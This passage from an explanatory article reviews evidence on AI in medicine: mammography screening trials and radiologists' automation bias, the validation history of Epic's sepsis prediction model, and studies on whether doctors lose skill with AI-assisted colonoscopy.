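The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, unlike the fall in interval cancers. But sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would still have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the rise therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, including any that were overdiagnosed, so the rise adds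 little to the detection figures.

Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Much of this difference is probably due to earlier detection, with similar cancers in the control group still to be diagnosed. Some may be due to overdiagnosis, and some to chance. The next screening rounds should help settle this, because if earlier detection explains most of the difference, fewer cancers will be left to find in the AI group.

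The trial did not measure deaths. It took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine, one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

### Larger programmes and other products

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, was more than four times as large. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women, 12 sites, 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Some authors worked for Vara, which makes the software.

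Two radiologists still read every scan. Vara's software tagged more than half of the scans as normal and applied a "safety net" to the 1.5% that looked most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these suspicious scans to be clear, the software displayed an alert that showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

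These figures depend on a large statistical correction, because the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They weighted the data to compare similar scans read by the same radiologists, and found little leftover bias when they checked for it. The correction looks reasonable, but random assignment would have given stronger evidence.

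PRAIM also gives more reason to worry about overdiagnosis. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women and accounted for more than half of the overall increase. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. The study did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

Results from one product or version may not apply to another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a program on Norwegian scans. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The update seems to have helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

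*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's program on 115,973 stored mammograms from the British National Health Service (NHS). The program had a higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran a silent trial at 12 sites, where they had to recalibrate the alarm threshold because of distribution shift. Scores also shifted in MASAI, where Transpara gave 7.2% of scans the top score, although its makers had set it to give that score to about 10%. When a system uses scores to assign readers, such a shift changes both the workload and the number of women whose scans get a second look.

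MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results when its final analysis appeared in January 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* lists other trials that were under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Even so, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark had already adopted the technology.

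### Whether the radiologist is a real check

Radiologists overrule many of the alarms these programs raise. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software placed at extra-high risk, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In PRAIM, they rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw. Some of those rejections may have been mistakes, which only follow-up will reveal. The alerts they accepted led them to find 204 cancers that they would otherwise have missed.

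Radiologists have a harder time correcting the software when it misses a cancer, because nothing prompts them to look again. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged normal and 30 seconds for scans with no tag or alert.

The PRAIM data weakly suggest that radiologists using the software overlooked more cancers in scans it had classed as normal. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 such scans in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The cancer counts are small, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so chance or selection could explain the difference.

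An eye-tracking experiment found a much larger effect. Sánchez describes how ten NHS readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included far more errors in the test set than readers meet in a real clinic, so the effect is probably smaller there.

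Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied wrong suggestions instead of missing ones. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks, and showed them suggested ratings supposedly from a new AI system, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

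| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of clinical software, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Still, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

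Experience gave more protection in a later experiment with brain scans, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of ratings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, too few to establish how strongly experience protects readers.

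Colleagues can mislead doctors too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. This matters for the comparison with standard practice because the second radiologist in MASAI's control group could also see the first one's decision.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the radiologist's judgement independent. MASAI and PRAIM showed the AI's marks only after the radiologist had read the scan, although MASAI showed the risk score and PRAIM the normal tag from the start. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, went further and hid the AI's result from the radiologists who first read the scans. If the software's score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when these radiologists had seen nothing wrong (*AI software as a third reader in breast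 cancer screening*).

Radiologists may find fewer cancers when the AI's result is hidden from them. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from letting radiologists see the AI's information as they read the scans, though the two studies also used different software. None of these studies compared the same program with its output shown and hidden, so it is unclear how much any of the precautions helped.

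MASAI also let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read scans alone. That fits the experiments, in which inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. Training in how AI works may not be enough, since physicians who had completed a 20-hour course still reasoned worse when a chatbot gave them bad advice.

The radiologists in these studies were also new to the software. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead people to rely on the software too much over time. Deskilling is another risk. Sánchez suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with the software and audit how well they perform without it, but he notes that this still needs testing.

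## Sepsis alerts: a hospital prediction model that failed, was rebuilt and was tested again

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors can usually tell afterwards that a patient had sepsis, but recognizing it while it is developing is much harder.

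Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It built the Epic Sepsis Model to warn doctors about sepsis. Every 15 minutes, the model uses data from each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert and decide what to do.

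The model is as narrow as the retinal and breast programs, since it returns only one number about one condition. But its inputs depend much more on what doctors already think. Unlike a retinal photograph, which looks the same whatever the doctor suspects, a medical record consists largely of what staff decided to measure, order or write down.

### How the model spread

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model relies less on chance patterns in the training data. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

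By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic did not charge for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Hospitals in this "Honor Roll" programme had to run a sepsis model, though Epic said it could be their own or another company's. Epic's free model was presumably the easiest choice for hospitals that already used its records software.

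Epic's own documents put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83, but nobody had independently validated the model, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. The table shows the results at an alert threshold of 6, which the hospital had adopted and which was within Epic's recommended range. The count of 1,709 missed cases was published, and the other three counts are calculated from the published totals.

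| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) and still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). Only 843 of these (about 12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. An alert was also fairly weak evidence of sepsis, which occurred in 6.6% of all hospitalisations and 5.4% of those without an alert.

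Doctors were already treating most of the 843. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 hospitalisations for each one in which an alert might have led to earlier treatment.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

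A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The AUROC would not have changed, because it covers every threshold. Tuning that only moved the threshold could not have helped much either, and Dutta and colleagues describe the weights in version 1 as fixed. Epic had a better answer to the researchers' criticism that the model was proprietary. It said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. Outside researchers without a customer's access still could not check it.

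### Why version 1 did worse than Epic had reported

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, blamed much of the gap on the labels, or answers, that the model learned from. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals bill for it differently. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although, as Singh put it, "we know that clinicians miss sepsis".

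Singh thought Epic had answered a less useful question, not that it had miscalculated. His team used a definition of sepsis closer to the ones federal health agencies use.

The model's inputs made this problem worse. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards is likely to be right but comes too late to help. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports that, in a study of about 77,000 hospitalised adults, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than chance, when researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began.

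Hospitals also differ in their patients. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the AUROC for each of those hospitals, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

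Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The hospitals differ so much that this average doesn't predict much about any one of them. None of the 11 results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, and this is more informative than the average.

Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. This is fair for sepsis, because all three studies tested version 1. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used version 2.

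### Version 2

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic started work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. It released the model, version 2, in 2022. Version 2 uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another during training, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The trees let the model use combinations of signs that a weighted sum would miss. The inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, blood tests, nurses' assessments and medicines given.

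Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers count an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. Hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients, which changes how much weight each input gets and not just the threshold.

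Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own data. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
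| Score threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases with no usable early score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1, run silently on the same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a blood test for lactate. Version 1 had failed most badly on these early scores. The vendor's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right this time.

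Differences between hospitals remained. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth's model ranked patients best, as measured by AUROC, but its alerts were not the most reliable, because sepsis was so rare there that only a fifth of them were real.

The last row of the table comes from a technical limit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until the results of a basic blood count are available, because early scores vary too much. Some patients met the definition of sepsis before then, so the researchers left them out. With them included, the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. Many of the excluded patients were probably visibly ill on arrival, but a hospital shouldn't expect the software to find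 them.

### How the method of counting changes the result

A long hospital stay can produce hundreds of scores, so researchers can judge the model once per stay or on every score separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay, with six false alerts for every true one, and 0.62 per score, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

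Counting by stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which ignores any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. But patients with sepsis typically stayed for a week, while half of those without it left within about five hours, which gave them little time to set off a false alarm.

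The 0.62 is low compared with other tests of individual scores. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, both using locally tuned models. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients at the same hour after admission and averaged the results, which is probably a harder test than ranking all the scores together.

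The better way to count depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so counting by score is closer to their workload. If the hospital only wants a list of patients to watch closely, counting by stay makes more sense. Counted that way, staff in the four-system study would have had to check four to eight alerts per case instead of 21 to 35.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to protect staff from overload. This means fewer alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which mutes the later, correct alert.

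The definition of sepsis matters as well. Dutta and colleagues silently ran a locally trained version 2 of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and scored it against three definitions.

| | Sepsis-3 (research) | SEP-1 (hospital quality reporting) | Adult Sepsis Event (public health monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
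| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value at a balanced threshold | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

With the same scores and patients, the AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but the share of alerts that are real is highest under Sepsis-3. Much of the second result comes from how common sepsis is under each definition. Version 1's AUROC of 0.63 in the original Michigan test also can't be compared directly with version 2's 0.82 there, because the researchers used different definitions. The side-by-side test is much better evidence that the model improved.

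Once alerts are live, they can also change the records that researchers use to judge them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if staff order cultures and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do so for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm is counted as a correct prediction. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated is not counted as a miss. Alerts can also appear less accurate than they are, because early treatment may prevent the organ failure that would have made an alert count as correct.

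Wong and colleagues collected their data after the four systems had switched on version 2, so the alerts may have inflated their results. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates matched those of earlier years and the hospitals had merely replaced one set of alerts with another. The first reason is not entirely convincing, since version 1's alerts could already have affected the earlier rates. But the two silent tests in Massachusetts produced AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89 by stay, within Wong and colleagues' range, so any inflation was probably small.

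### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

None of these studies measured whether version 2 helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with any version of the Epic model. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1.

That study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes, which makes the result hard to trust. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis diagnosis die in one year. If the hospital diagnoses 25 more people the next year, all with mild cases that they survive, the death rate falls from 20% to 16% even though 20 people still die. The same objection may apply to the reductions Epic has cited from two customers, 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale.

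Epic (2021) also cited an independent study that found patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment. The study was apparently a randomised trial in an emergency department, which would make it the best evidence for version 1. The alerts in that trial also went to pharmacists, so part of the benefit may have come from how the hospital organised its response.

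Researchers have reported higher accuracy for three other systems, and some evidence on care or survival. The most striking result is for COMPOSER, from the University of California, San Diego. International Business Times UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital by* reports that, in a study of more than 6,000 admissions, sepsis deaths fell by 17% after two emergency departments started using it. This was another before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall. The article also repeats a Florida hospital's claim that a different system halved its sepsis deaths, but this is even weaker evidence because it comes from the hospital itself.

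TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) comes from Johns Hopkins University. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) presents the Johns Hopkins research as an exception in a field that had mostly relied on old records. Following patients while doctors use a system is a real advance, but doctors who respond quickly to alerts may differ in other ways from those who don't, and only random assignment properly accounts for those differences.

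The best recent evidence on Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University, concerns its accuracy. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at another health system's emergency departments and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. The model seems to transfer well between hospitals, but this study did not measure deaths.

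How staff respond to an alert may matter as much as the model. Epic's Deterioration Index, which is designed to identify patients who are getting worse for any reason, had a pooled AUROC of only 0.79 in the meta-analysis. RWJBarnabas Health sent its most urgent alerts straight to rapid response teams at 11 hospitals. According to *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* in Becker's Hospital Review, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays in which a team came to the bedside rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. This was also a comparison over time, but it does show that staff acted on the alerts.

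### Testing and monitoring at each hospital

Wong and colleagues write that American health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, but give no figure. The published tests of version 2 cover only six health systems. Other hospitals may have run their own tests, but patients and outside researchers can't learn from unpublished results.

Local testing takes staff and money. An editorial that accompanied the original Michigan study argued that health systems should pay data scientists to evaluate these models, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. Some hospitals told STAT that the Epic model had helped their patients, but only after they had spent at least a year refining it. A small hospital may not be able to afford this work, even though the software is free.

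A model that works well in one group of patients still needs to be tested in others. Epic has a separate model for children, and TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of it on 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model found 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, but only 22% of those among Black children, and only 3% of its alerts were for children who had sepsis. The researchers worried that hospitals might install it to satisfy rules on sepsis screening and then feel safer than they should.

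Hospitals also need to keep checking a model after its first test. Sepsis alerts rose sharply across 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, as Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports. A separate STAT analysis found that version 1 had become less accurate as the mix of patients changed. Dutta and colleagues checked version 2 week by week and saw no decline, but they followed it for less than six months, in 2024, when there was no disruption comparable to the pandemic. After the COVID-19 study, Singh advised hospitals to plan for surges in alerts, because even well-resourced hospitals have limited staff to answer them.

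## Colonoscopy and whether doctors lose skill when AI assists them

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back out. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over five to ten years. Doctors can usually remove them during the examination, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it. But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors still miss 10% to 20% of adenomas. Some are hidden behind a fold or under residue, and others appear on the screen but nobody notices them.

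Detection software helps only with adenomas that appear on the screen. A neural network analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining of the colon. Some systems also make a sound. The doctor still decides what to remove.

### What the adenoma detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a reasonable proxy for the ideal measure, which is how many of a doctor's patients later develop bowel cancer. Only about one patient in 1,000 does so each year, too few to assess one doctor. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer after colonoscopy.

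This link probably exists because doctors who find more adenomas inspect the whole bowel more carefully. Software could weaken the link, because a box around a tiny adenoma raises the detection rate without making the doctor more thorough. A letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raised this concern. The rate also counts each patient only once, so a doctor gets no credit for finding a second adenoma in the same patient.

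### Gains in trials and in routine practice

Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. Wang and colleagues reported a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% in 1,058 patients. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate by about a fifth and added nine seconds to the inspection. Doctors using the software also removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless.

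Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. In the Wang trial, doctors using the software found 185 adenomas smaller than 5 mm, compared with 102 in the control group. For larger adenomas the figures were 77 and 58, a difference that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, which are usually large or look more abnormal under the microscope, are the most closely linked to later cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two randomised trials in people whose stool test had found blood. Neither trial found more advanced disease with the software.

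Results from ordinary clinics are more modest. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 examinations. The adenoma detection rate was 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it, while the rate for advanced adenomas was 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial among very experienced doctors, found no benefit, possibly because these doctors already missed little. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions one large trial in routine practice that found a higher detection rate with AI.

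No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (El‐Sayed, Geelani and colleagues, 2026) describes how guideline panels reviewed largely the same evidence and disagreed. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends the software, a *BMJ* panel recommends against it, and the American Gastroenterological Association takes no position. The main worry is that finding more tiny adenomas will lead many people to have unnecessary repeat colonoscopies.

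### Two studies of unaided skill

In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Two studies have tested whether this happens in colonoscopy.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres in ACCEPT, a large trial of the software. The centres introduced the software in late 2021, after which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before its introduction with unaided examinations from the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%.

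Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp estimated by eye to be at least 5 mm.

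| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI on | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later unaided detection | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| AI-assisted examinations analysed, per doctor | 39 | 181 | 93 |
| What counts as a detection | Adenoma of any size | Polyp of at least 5 mm | Polyp of at least 5 mm |

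The inexperienced Norwegian doctors improved while they had the software, but Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting change in either group. The inexperienced group's average detection rate was still above its original level in the last phase, largely because three doctors with below-average rates did very few examinations in that phase. If every doctor had returned to their original rate, the group would have scored 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.3% observed.

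### Why the results might differ

The gap between the two studies may partly be chance. Among experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of a detection after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with the detection rate falling to about 23%, rising to about 31%, or landing anywhere in between. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time if the true effects were the same.

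Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. On this view, doctors who are used to the boxes look less actively when the boxes are missing, and recover once they stop expecting them. An experiment that found reduced eye movements during AI-assisted colonoscopy offers some support. If this is right, "deskilling" is a slightly misleading name for what happened in Poland, because the doctors had picked up a bad habit rather than lost an ability. The Norwegian averages could also hide a brief dip just after the doctors stopped using the software.

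Length of exposure probably doesn't explain the gap. The Polish doctors had used the software for only about three months, and the Norwegian doctors each did more AI-assisted examinations in the data analysed. If exposure alone eroded skill, the Norwegian doctors should have lost more. Reliance may matter more. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, and some found its sound disturbing. If they largely ignored it, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

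The studies also measured different things. In Poland, doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per examination before and after AI was introduced (0.062 and 0.063), which suggests that they mostly missed smaller ones. The Norwegian measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have captured much of a decline like this. In both studies, therefore, AI may have had little effect on the detection of larger growths. But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the Polish data can't rule out a substantial change in either direction.

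A more basic weakness of the Polish comparison is that other things changed when the software arrived. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, even though the second figure leaves out the first 100 at each centre. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that the doctors may have paid less attention because they were doing about twice as many colonoscopies. But they may not have been much busier overall, since the extra diagnostic work partly replaced screening. Inspection times would help to settle this, but the researchers didn't have them.

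A change in the patients seems at least as likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. The detection rate on AI days was also lower than before the software arrived, which could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the software only partly made up for a loss of skill. Data from similar centres without AI over the same months could have distinguished these explanations.

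The decline was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates. In The Hospitalist, the researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Their paper also gives regression to the mean as a possible explanation, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a loss of skill for two reasons. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make finding a polyp more likely. The published comparison of the first and last phases seems to adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients, so it could hide a modest loss. These doctors also had well over a year to improve through ordinary practice, which could have offset a loss.

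A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline while they continued to use AI on other patients. The letter in *Endoscopy* notes that, in the same data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in examinations without the software as in those with it. The letter suggests that the software's boxes may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the study was observational, and the two randomised trials that Puig and Pellisé discuss found no significant difference in advanced disease.

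If AI does reduce unaided detection, the earlier trials may have overstated its benefits. A trial run in Poland only after the software arrived would have appeared to show a gain, with detection rates of 22.4% without the software and 25.3% with it, although the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they had it. Any trial in which the same doctors examine both groups could have this problem.

### When the software is absent or wrong

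Rosenbluth quotes Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who asks whether the loss of skill matters. The stethoscope made older ways of examining the chest obsolete, and few people regret it. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies that AI is different because its performance can decline over time, so it needs people who can supervise it.

Polyp detectors are narrow AI and depend heavily on the doctor's skill, because they can't steer the camera, wash away residue or look behind a fold. El‐Sayed and colleagues note that many learned mainly from adenomas and do worse on sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer. A doctor who has stopped searching actively is less likely to catch what the software misses, much as radiologists were less likely to catch cancers that AI prompts failed to mark.

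The software can also break down, or a doctor may move to a hospital without it. If the Polish decline is real, these doctors would then find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. If the usual link between detection and cancer holds, their patients would have roughly a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy. That estimate is probably too high, since the missed adenomas seem to have been mostly small.

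### Ways to protect skill

One common proposal, reported by The Decoder, is regular practice without AI. Pilots similarly get special training to keep up their skills in the age of autopilot. But the Polish doctors already did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, alternating days did not prevent it. Longer breaks might work better, given the Norwegian results, but neither study compared different schedules. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, with each doctor working with and without AI in a random order.

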